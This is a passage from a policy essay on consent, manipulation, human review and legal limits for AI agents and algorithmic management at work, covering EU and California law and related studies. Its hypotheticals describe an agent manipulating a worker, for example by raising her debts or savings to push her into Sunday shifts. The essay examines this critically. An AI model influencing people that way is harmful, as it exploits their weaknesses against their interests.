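A persistent agent makes each condition harder to meet. In a hypothetical example, a warehouse worker agrees in January to let her employer's agent read her messages about shifts to plan the rota. In April the employer switches to a new model that also estimates how likely each worker is to resign. In September the employer starts using these estimates to decide who gets training. Nobody has lied to her and she has never withdrawn her consent, but she agreed only to the rota planning.

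She lacked information in January because the employer had not yet thought of the September use. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that consent should specify what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and carry out. With such a list, the employer would have had to ask again before estimating anyone's chance of resigning. But *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which concerns the permissions people give their own AI agents, warns that steps a user approves separately can combine into a risk the user never accepted. Similarly, a worker might agree to let an agent see her break times, her sick days and her requests for lighter work, without realising that together they suggest she is pregnant.

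People often don't understand what they have agreed to, even when nothing changes. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required users to give up their first-born child in exchange for access. About 98% missed the clause. With an agent, even someone who reads the terms carefully may not know how the software will apply them. *Anumati* (2026) points out that a replacement model can interpret the same rule differently. One model might treat "I can't do Sunday, my mum's in hospital" as a message about Sunday, while its successor also stores a note about the mother's health.

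People may withdraw consent too late to undo much. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that other agents may carry on as if the person still agreed, and that companies that received the data may already have stored it. If the warehouse worker withdraws in October, her employer can delete her messages, but she has already missed the training. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight commercial agents and found that a user's permission could outlast the situation that had justified it. Tests on three agent systems confirmed that someone could exploit the leftover permission. Matching permissions more closely to their purpose reduced the problem but did not remove it.

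Software that staff already have can also gain new uses. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), a statement by Austria's trade union federation, ÖGB, Anthropic's new Smart Reports feature lets companies analyse how their staff use AI and identify use that looks inefficient or private. Under some settings, the company can link the results to individuals. An employee who began using the assistant to draft emails may not have expected it to produce reports about her.

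### When refusing has a price

A worker's signature is weak evidence of consent, and so is her staying in the job, because she could lose her whole income by refusing, while her employer would lose only one of many workers.

Refusing to be monitored can become expensive even if nobody threatens anyone. Suppose an insurer covers five drivers with expected claims of $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them $600 to cover its costs. It then offers a tracking device, and drivers who accept it pay only their own expected claims. Each driver would pay up to $150 a year to avoid being tracked.

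The two safest drivers accept, because they save more than their lost privacy is worth to them. The other three cost an average of $800, so the insurer has to raise the untracked price to $800. The $600 driver now accepts too, because $600 plus $150 of lost privacy is less than $800. That leaves two drivers who cost an average of $900, so the insurer raises the price to $900. The $800 driver still refuses, because $800 plus $150 of lost privacy is more than $900.

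| Expected claims | Premium before | Premium after | Accepts tracking? | Gain or loss, counting privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $600 | $200 | Yes | +$250 |
| $400 | $600 | $400 | Yes | +$50 |
| $600 | $600 | $600 | Yes | −$150 |
| $800 | $600 | $900 | No | −$300 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $900 | No | −$300 |

The insurer collects $3,000 either way. The driver in the middle pays the same as before, but she has agreed to tracking and lost her privacy. Economists call this unravelling, and the legal scholar Scott Peppet applied the idea to privacy in 2011. If nobody minded being tracked, unravelling would continue until only the riskiest driver refused, and her refusal would reveal her risk as clearly as the device would.

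Real markets need not unravel this far. In the American insurance programme described earlier, many drivers refused tracking despite large discounts. The more people refuse simply because they dislike tracking, the less insurers can infer from a refusal about how someone drives. The numerical example leaves out the accidents that tracking prevents, and preventing them could be worth more than the lost privacy. A government could forbid insurers from charging more for refusal, but that would also limit the discounts. If the untracked price had stayed at $600 in the example, the insurer would have collected $600 less than its costs.

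The same thing can happen at work. If a call centre offers a bonus to anyone who lets software score their calls, the most confident workers will accept first, and a manager may start to wonder what the others are hiding.

Bystanders don't get the chance to refuse. A shop assistant who wears a recording headset and serves 100 customers a day captures 25,000 conversations in a year of 250 working days, and only the assistant has consented. A sign at the door tells customers about the recording, but their only alternative is to shop elsewhere. The shop could protect them better by deleting their voices immediately than by asking each customer for consent.

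### Hidden influence and careless influence

A worker can agree to let an agent remind her about shifts, but it is less clear whether she can agree to let it manipulate her. That depends partly on what manipulation is.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence over another person's decisions. In its example, a manager at a car dealership wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she argues that customers shop later in summer, or if she offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who goes home. In both cases the staff know what she is doing and decide for themselves, although coercion leaves them only one acceptable choice. If she makes that threat without the power to carry it out, she manipulates them, because they misunderstand the choice they face.

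An agent can manipulate someone by saying only true things. For example, it could bring up a worker's wedding savings shortly before it mentions Sunday shifts. Susser and colleagues worry most about hidden influence that targets a particular person's weaknesses. An agent with months of records on a worker could do this well.

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects this definition in *(Online) manipulation* (2021), using an example from Anne Barnhill. A father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk considers this manipulation even if she sees exactly what her father is doing. Susser and colleagues have a reply to such cases. If the daughter could have resisted, she gave in to a bad reason, and if she couldn't, her father coerced her. That seems too neat, because most people would call the father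 manipulative without thinking he had forced her.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it. A pushy salesman would then be manipulative only with customers who didn't notice what he was doing, and governments might educate customers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they also call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to result in manipulation.

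Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method of getting someone to do something without caring whether it shows them any reasons to do it. This definition fits software that learns by trial better than the hidden-influence account does. Suppose an algorithm learns that messages mentioning debts fill the most Sunday shifts, though nobody at the company planned it. Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only if someone means to hide it, so they would struggle to classify this case. For Klenk it is clearly manipulation, because the company chose a system that sends whatever works and didn't care whether the messages gave workers a reason to take the shifts.

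Klenk's definition of manipulation also covers a parent who distracts a toddler to get the child's shoes on. He accepts this because he doesn't assume that all manipulation is wrong. His definition is therefore better for finding influence that needs a justification than for deciding what to ban.

Consent could sometimes provide that justification, even for influence that works only while the person doesn't notice it. Susser and colleagues describe friends who secretly share articles about the calories in alcohol so that someone who already wants to drink less will see them. She stays sober, but they have manipulated her. If she had asked them a week earlier to do whatever they could to help her drink less, she would have known they were trying to influence her, but not which articles were part of the effort. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the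 drug or a placebo.

Such patients know the purpose of the trial, what might happen to them and when it ends. They can usually find out afterwards which treatment they received. An agent could meet the same standard by keeping a log that the person can read later. Without the log she could hardly withdraw, because she would not notice when the agent went too far. But a worker can't validly consent to an aim that her employer conceals, because she doesn't know what she is agreeing to. The eight-week political trial suggested that employers may not gain much from concealment anyway.

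### Asking an agent to hold you to your goals

Consent is most convincing when a person chooses the goal, the agent and the penalty. In a commitment contract, such as those on StickK, a person sets a target and stakes money or something else of value, which they lose if they miss the target.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested such a contract with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could put money into an account for six months, and the bank gave it to charity if a urine test then showed nicotine. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed up, but the group offered it, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The difference lasted at least a year.

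In 2015 Scott Halpern and colleagues compared deposits with simple rewards among 2,538 employees of an American pharmacy company and their friends and relatives. Some could earn about $800 for quitting smoking. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back with a $650 reward if they quit.

| Offer | Accepted | Not smoking for six months, among everyone offered |
|---|---|---|
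| Reward only | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| Deposit and reward | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Usual help | | 6.0% |

Among people who would have accepted either offer, the deposit led to an estimated 13 more quitters per 100. Penalties therefore seem to work well for the minority who want them. But more than 80% of people offered the deposit turned it down, so an employer who imposed it on everyone could not claim that staff would have chosen it.

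Signing up for a contract doesn't prove that it suits the person. Anett John offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings plan in which they chose their own penalty for missing payments, and 55% of those who joined defaulted and paid the penalty. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts to exercise more and, separately, contracts to exercise less. About half of the people who took the first kind also took the second. Some who took both were presumably confused or being agreeable.

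A commitment contract also raises the question of which wishes count when a person changes her mind. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person resembles several selves with competing preferences. In Schrage's example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any supplier renewal above a 5% threshold, then at 11pm orders it to push one through. If the agent obeys, it sides with the tired self who wants to go to bed over the self who set the rule. Schrage would have the agent record the conflict and point it out to her. For important decisions, it would also ask what had changed since she made the rule.

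Schrage gives more weight to instructions that someone wrote after reflection and away from temptation, but he lets them revise those instructions and doesn't assume that the earlier self is always right. This is sensible, but he has not tested it in a trial. A simple version would let a smoker cancel her contract with a week's notice, so that she could leave after a considered change of mind but not because of a craving on Saturday night.

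He would also let employees write their own instructions, or "charter", for such an agent. The employer could check only that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it and that departures from it are visible. The last check is risky if the employer can see the departures, because it would learn exactly when each worker's resolve tends to fail.

### Agreeing as a group

An employer can replace one worker who refuses monitoring more easily than a whole workforce. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) describes unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent a workplace's staff) that used this collective strength to change how systems work.

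At Boliden, a Swedish mining company, a wifi system tracks where workers are. The local agreement gives each worker an anonymous number, and a union representative has to enter a password before anyone can see the names in an emergency. Deutsche Telekom may collect performance data only for groups of at least five employees. Workers can see their own results, but team leaders may not ask for them. The American parcel company UPS agreed not to install new cameras facing its drivers, and can't discipline anyone on location data alone.

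Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas chose the order in which they cleaned rooms until an app began setting it for them. Their union obtained the app's data, and a member's son wrote a script that found hundreds of occasions when someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. The housekeepers also mapped the zigzag routes the app had sent them on and showed the maps to its developers during negotiations. The resulting agreement gave them back control over their work. Very few individuals could have gathered that evidence before deciding whether to click "accept".

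Doellgast and colleagues looked for cases where workers' representatives were active, so their examples don't show how often bargaining succeeds. They conclude that bargaining works best where workers have strong collective rights and employers can't easily escape an agreement, for instance by outsourcing the work. According to NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, workers in any German workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council that shares decisions on monitoring and dismissal procedures. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, reports that these councils have a legal right to bring in technical experts.

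Works councils can lose influence over software once it is running. At one German logistics company, the council stopped management from using new software to cut jobs or raise targets, but workers had no ongoing role in running it because management knew far more than they did about how it worked.

The OECD tested consultation more directly. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturers in which workers tried a simulated management system. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed changes to its design. They agreed on a version they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

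In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite the experiment as evidence that consultation achieved both. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the participants judged a simulation and came from a country with unusually strong works councils. Aloisi and De Stefano argue more convincingly that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that they should be able to bargain over whether to introduce it and how to design it.

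The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* finds that sharing decisions with workers, if anything, slightly improves a firm's performance, though employers may fear the opposite. But the best evidence covers arrangements that barely restrict employers, so we can infer little from it about a works council that can block a system. In Britain, ministers have been consulting on whether to make employers consult staff before introducing monitoring tools, according to TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*. Hodge (2026) reported on 3 December, in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, that the government was still considering the matter.

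A group can also agree to something that some of its members dislike. The Japanese supermarket chain AEON uses software called Mr Smile to assess employees' expressions and tone of voice in 240 stores. The union didn't oppose it and reported no complaints, but the software would still assess an employee who hated it. A collective agreement could let such employees opt out, as American football players can refuse to take part in their clubs' sleep studies.

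People who face government monitoring rarely have a union to bargain for them. One substitute is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and recommend a policy. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 members of the public to discuss facial recognition and similar technology. The members called for stronger laws and an independent regulator, but the government didn't have to follow their advice. Amsterdam likewise tested its welfare model on real applicants despite objections from its council of benefit recipients. An assembly's approval would be closer to consent if the assembly could also stop a project.

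### Expiring consent and duties of loyalty

One way to handle changes to an agent is to make consent expire. *Anumati* describes a system in which an AI agent must agree to a service's policy again when the policy changes or when the agent starts acting for a different person. A similar rule could require an employer to ask staff for consent again whenever it changed the model, the rules or its use of their data.

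It is hard to decide how often workers should be asked to renew their consent. If five systems each changed once a month and asked again every time, a worker would get 60 requests a year and would probably approve most of them unread. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people already tend to give agents more access than necessary, and that their choices depend heavily on how sensitive the data are and who will receive them. It would make sense to ask again when the sensitivity or the recipient changes, and otherwise once a year. An expiry date will change very little if silence counts as renewal.

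Expiry doesn't make refusing any easier, since the warehouse worker would face the same pressure in September as in January. A duty of loyalty would instead restrict what the operator may do even with her consent. Lawyers and doctors already have such duties to their clients and patients. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed extending them to companies that hold people's data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog would forbid such companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them.

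*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, to AI agents. Under that law, an agent owes loyalty to its principal, the person it acts for. An AI personal assistant acts for its user, but an AI manager acts for the employer. Ordinary agency law would therefore make the manager loyal to the employer, and a duty to the worker would need a separate legal basis.

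Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from using people's data against them. The conflict is especially plain at work, where an employer's agent can't be fully loyal to a worker during a pay negotiation, because it would then have to tell her the most the employer would pay.

A narrower duty would be easier to apply. It could forbid an agent from using what a worker confides about her debts, health or family to get her to accept worse terms. It could also forbid her employer from asking her to waive the rule. The employer could still offer her extra money for Sunday shifts, and she could refuse.

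## Human review, appeals and legal limits

A rule that forbids an agent from using a worker's debts against her is useful only if someone notices when the agent breaks it. Laws on automated decisions mostly leave the noticing to a person who reviews the software's output, or to the person affected by the decision, who can complain.

### Review in 72 seconds

Suppose software flags 400 people for misconduct every day, and one reviewer has eight hours to check them. She has 72 seconds for each case if she takes no breaks. In that time she can read a score and a short summary, but she can't listen to a ten-minute call or ask for the worker's side.

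Meaningful human review means review by a person who has the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. The more often the software is wrong, the more a reviewer has to correct. In the earlier example in which 1% of people were offenders, only about 15% of the flags were correct. At that rate, about 338 of the 400 people flagged would be innocent, so a good reviewer would reject most of the flags. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each case could check 48 in an eight-hour day, so the operator would need nine reviewers to check all 400 in a day.

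Some real reviews have been far quicker than 72 seconds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed them off in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up routine payments and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

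Reviewers with more time may still accept the software's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Some said they lacked time or feared trouble with their supervisors. A low rate would be right if the software made hardly any mistakes, so it doesn't prove that the clerks reviewed badly. To judge how well they reviewed, someone would have to check a sample of the results they didn't change.

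### When people overrule software

Overruling software more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, with most of their overrides no better than random, while the other 10% did better than the algorithm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who ignored the results of a job test more often hired workers who left sooner.

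In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did slightly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Human reviewers are therefore most useful on cases they can judge better than the software.

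A human reviewer may be able to catch a software error because she has information the software lacks. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's records.

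Reviewers are much worse at noticing bias, because it rarely shows in a single file. In an experiment for the European Commission's research centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and that front-line staff then take the blame for the errors. He proposed that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their proposed form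 of oversight works, and that the public then be able to review and reject the plan.

Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, but much of the research behind his criticism concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when making the decision. A reviewer deciding whether a worker was late on Tuesday can check the rota and ask her, so oversight may work better for accusations about the past than for predictions.

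Operators can also change how people review cases. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people relied less on an AI's wrong advice if they had to think before seeing it, for instance by making their own decision first, but they liked these versions of the system less. Operators can plant cases with known answers too, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If a reviewer approves 14 of 20 planted false accusations, the operator knows that the reviewer is catching only about 30% of the errors.

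### Who appeals and how often they win

Appeals can correct some of what reviewers miss, but few people make them. The American health policy organisation KFF found that in 2023 private insurers in Medicare, the government programme mainly for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

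Those percentages imply that appeals overturned about 306,000 refusals. If a quarter of the refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, about 700,000 more mistakes went uncorrected. The true number could be much lower, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. KFF's figures also don't show how many of the refusals came from software.

Content ID, YouTube's automated system for finding copyrighted material, made about 722 million claims against videos in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won 60% of the disputes. For most people, a claim on one video isn't worth disputing, even if it is wrong.

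The people who appeal may also differ from those who don't. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that minority homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, were less likely to appeal their property tax valuations, less likely to win, and got smaller reductions when they did. An appeals system can therefore widen a gap between groups even if it takes each complaint seriously. A worker has a further reason not to complain, because the employer that hears her appeal also decides her future shifts.

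An operator that waits for appeals may correct one person's case and leave the same error in others. Robodebt ran for more than two years after a tribunal member first ruled its income averaging unlawful, because the ruling settled only the case before him. If an appeal uncovers a software fault, the operator should find everyone it affected. The operator should also recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions, since the people concerned may have lacked time to appeal or feared reprisals.

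### What the EU bans outright

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI regardless of any review. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first relevant ban covers social scoring by companies as well as governments. It applies to AI that evaluates people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A scheme like Rongcheng's would be hard to defend if it used AI, because a traffic ticket could affect someone's access to a loan. An employer may still score a worker's sales to decide her sales bonus.

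The Act bans AI systems whose subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that brings up a worker's debts to get her to take one Sunday shift might not meet that test. Under the Act, harm can build up over time, so an agent that kept her working every weekend for a year would be easier to challenge.

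The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. A call centre in the EU therefore can't use software to judge from a worker's voice whether she is angry, but the ban does not cover software that reads a transcript and labels her words hostile. Under the guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and does not allow employers to monitor stress generally.

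Most AI that manages workers is legal but falls into the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which includes systems that evaluate performance, allocate tasks based on personal traits or help decide on dismissals. Employers will have to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee these systems. They will also have to tell workers about a system before using it and keep its logs for at least six months.

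None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave final approval to an amendment to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An employer could therefore install a system in 2026 and run it for a year before the Act required a trained reviewer.

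### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

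An employer can try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve each decision. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Dismissals may therefore still count as "solely" automated in law if a reviewer approves 400 of them in a day.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the article in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and said the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have been stuck, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA claimed to have made no decision. Workers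 could face the same problem if their employer bought scores from a software company.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments separate from the already enacted amendment to the AI Act. The revised article would list the cases in which companies may automate decisions, and a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

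National governments seemed to resist this change. An early Council draft dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In the European Parliament, a June draft report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October, but negotiations could not start until Parliament had agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore still applied unchanged in early December 2026.

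Other parts of the package could also affect workers. The privacy campaign group noyb warns in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would generally presume that companies may process personal data in the context of AI. The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse a request for data if they consider it an abuse of the right of access. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A European Trade Union Institute study, described in Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

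Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already loosened its version. Under a 2025 law, companies can generally automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects drivers, couriers and other platform workers more than Article 22 of the GDPR does, and its rules on automated management also cover the self-employed. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

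These rights cover decisions that software made or "supported", so a platform can't avoid them by having a manager give final approval. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, and may not punish reviewers for overruling the software. The directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or data gathered while they are not working.

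Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A courier generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so couriers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for the national law. The directive also doesn't cover ordinary employees, so a warehouse worker whose employer uses the same scheduling software as a delivery app would have to rely on the GDPR until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

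### California's four laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and monitoring at work on 30 September 2026.

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Limits automated discipline and dismissal |
| SB 951 | Makes employers say in mass layoff notices if AI or automation is replacing the jobs |
| AB 1883 | Restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems |
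| AB 1331 | Generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms |

These descriptions follow Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) overstates the laws when it reports that they ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but allows it to rely "primarily" on one if a person corroborates the result.

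The human reviewer may corroborate the software's recommendation with the same data the software used. Suppose a faulty door sensor records a worker as late ten times. The software recommends a warning, and a manager opens the sensor's log, sees ten late arrivals and confirms the recommendation. This appears to satisfy the law, although the manager has only repeated the software's mistake. If he also looked at messages the worker sent from her desk on those mornings, he might discover the fault. The dismissal that Luna recommended would probably have passed either check, because the worker really had been late to most of his shifts.

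Earlier versions of the bill were stricter, and one would have required an independent human investigation even when software only assisted a decision (California Legislature). The table compares the enacted law with the June draft, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026).

| | Draft of June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
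| Human check on a decision based primarily on software | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| What the worker can request | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A description of the data |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned if the employer intends to use it in employment decisions | Banned if the employer predicts and punishes the use of legal rights |

The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed workers' own right to sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead, from 1 July 2027. The law gives workers no right of appeal. It also exempts workplaces where the union contract both explicitly waives the law and protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

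SB 947 does not define "primarily", so an employer might describe a score as one of several factors and claim that it doesn't have to corroborate the score or notify the worker. The law partly guards against this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the worker may never learn that software was involved, because an employer that denies relying primarily on it doesn't have to tell her.

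### Software that isn't AI

Laws also differ in what software they cover. The AI Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Stan reports the OECD's warning that most of the workplace tools in its survey are not AI, so rules written for AI may not cover them. Such rules would also not cover Robodebt's division of annual income by 26, or a database search that stops a blacklisted debtor from buying a plane ticket.

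SB 947 covers systems derived from statistics or data analysis as well as AI, but it excludes calculators and databases. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, notes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that a tool doesn't have to be marketed as AI to be covered. The law is less clear about a short script that counts late arrivals and recommends a warning after the third. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive avoid much of this problem by regulating automated decisions of any kind. This is the better approach, because losing a job over a wrong count harms a worker just as much when the program is simple.

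### Costs and enforcement

California's business groups opposed SB 947 because of its cost. According to the committee's summary of their arguments, they warned that even the smallest firms would face heavy paperwork and lawsuits over any misstep, and argued that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. There was less disagreement about the principle of human review. At a 2025 hearing on an earlier bill, SB 7, employers' representatives accepted that employment decisions need "a human in the loop", according to CalChamber's *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025).

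California's chamber of commerce put the cost of SB 7 at up to $1 billion (CalChamber, 2025), which is at most about $55 for each of the state's roughly 18 million employees. The figure comes from an opponent of the bill and doesn't apply to SB 947, which is much narrower. SB 7 would also have required employers to notify workers before using such systems for most decisions. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, partly because he thought this requirement burdened businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 dropped the requirement, which addresses much of his objection.

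The $500 penalty for a violation may be too small to make careless employers comply. If a proper review takes half an hour of a manager's time at $40 an hour, skipping it saves $20, so the expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the chance of getting caught is above 4%. Courts can also award damages and lawyers' fees in cases that officials bring, which would make breaking the law riskier for a large employer.

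In Europe, the best-documented penalties for automated management come from the GDPR. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million for breaches affecting more than 35,000 riders. Among other failings, the company had used automated systems to rank riders and assign orders without giving them the required ways to get human intervention and contest the results. The fine was about €140 a rider. The same authority had fined the company €2.6 million over similar practices more than three years earlier.

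### What a worker needs to contest a decision

If an employer dismissed a warehouse worker because software recorded three unexcused late arrivals, SB 947 would require the employer to notify her that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice would also have to include a contact for more information and state that the employer may not retaliate, but it wouldn't have to list the days she was late.

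A useful notice would list the three dates and times, quote the rule, and say how the software classified any excuse she gave. If it shows that the software ignored her message about a cancelled train, she can send the message again with proof of the cancellation. The notice should also tell her who reviewed the case, how long she has to appeal and whether the dismissal takes effect in the meantime. In a 2025 case about a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula does not adequately explain the decision. The company has to explain in plain terms how it used the person's data, for example by showing how different data would have changed the result.

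The employer can answer an appeal properly only if it has kept the evidence. For a decision by a language model, the log should hold the records the model read, the operator's instructions, the model's version and its full output. Rerunning the case months later is a poor substitute, because the model may give a different answer or the provider may have withdrawn the model. The log should also record what the reviewer opened and for how long, which would reveal a 72-second review. Storing this about everyone would create a privacy problem. An operator could limit the problem by keeping the detailed evidence only for people it sanctions, until their time to appeal runs out.

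Some faults don't show up in any one person's file. The Assembly committee describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut in front of them, which cost some drivers their bonuses. A driver could dispute a single incident, but an auditor who watched a random sample of the flagged videos could discover that the software kept making the same mistake. An audit should report how often the system wrongly flags people in different groups, how often reviewers reject its flags, and how many appeals succeed. The auditor also needs to examine people the system didn't flag to find out how many offenders it misses.

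Audit requirements achieve little if employers can decide whether the requirements apply to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers make that assessment themselves, so those without a published audit may not have broken the law. The word "primarily" in SB 947 leaves employers with a similar choice.

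A school district in Houston, Texas, used a software company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' lawsuit go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

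## Near-total enforcement and the concentration of power

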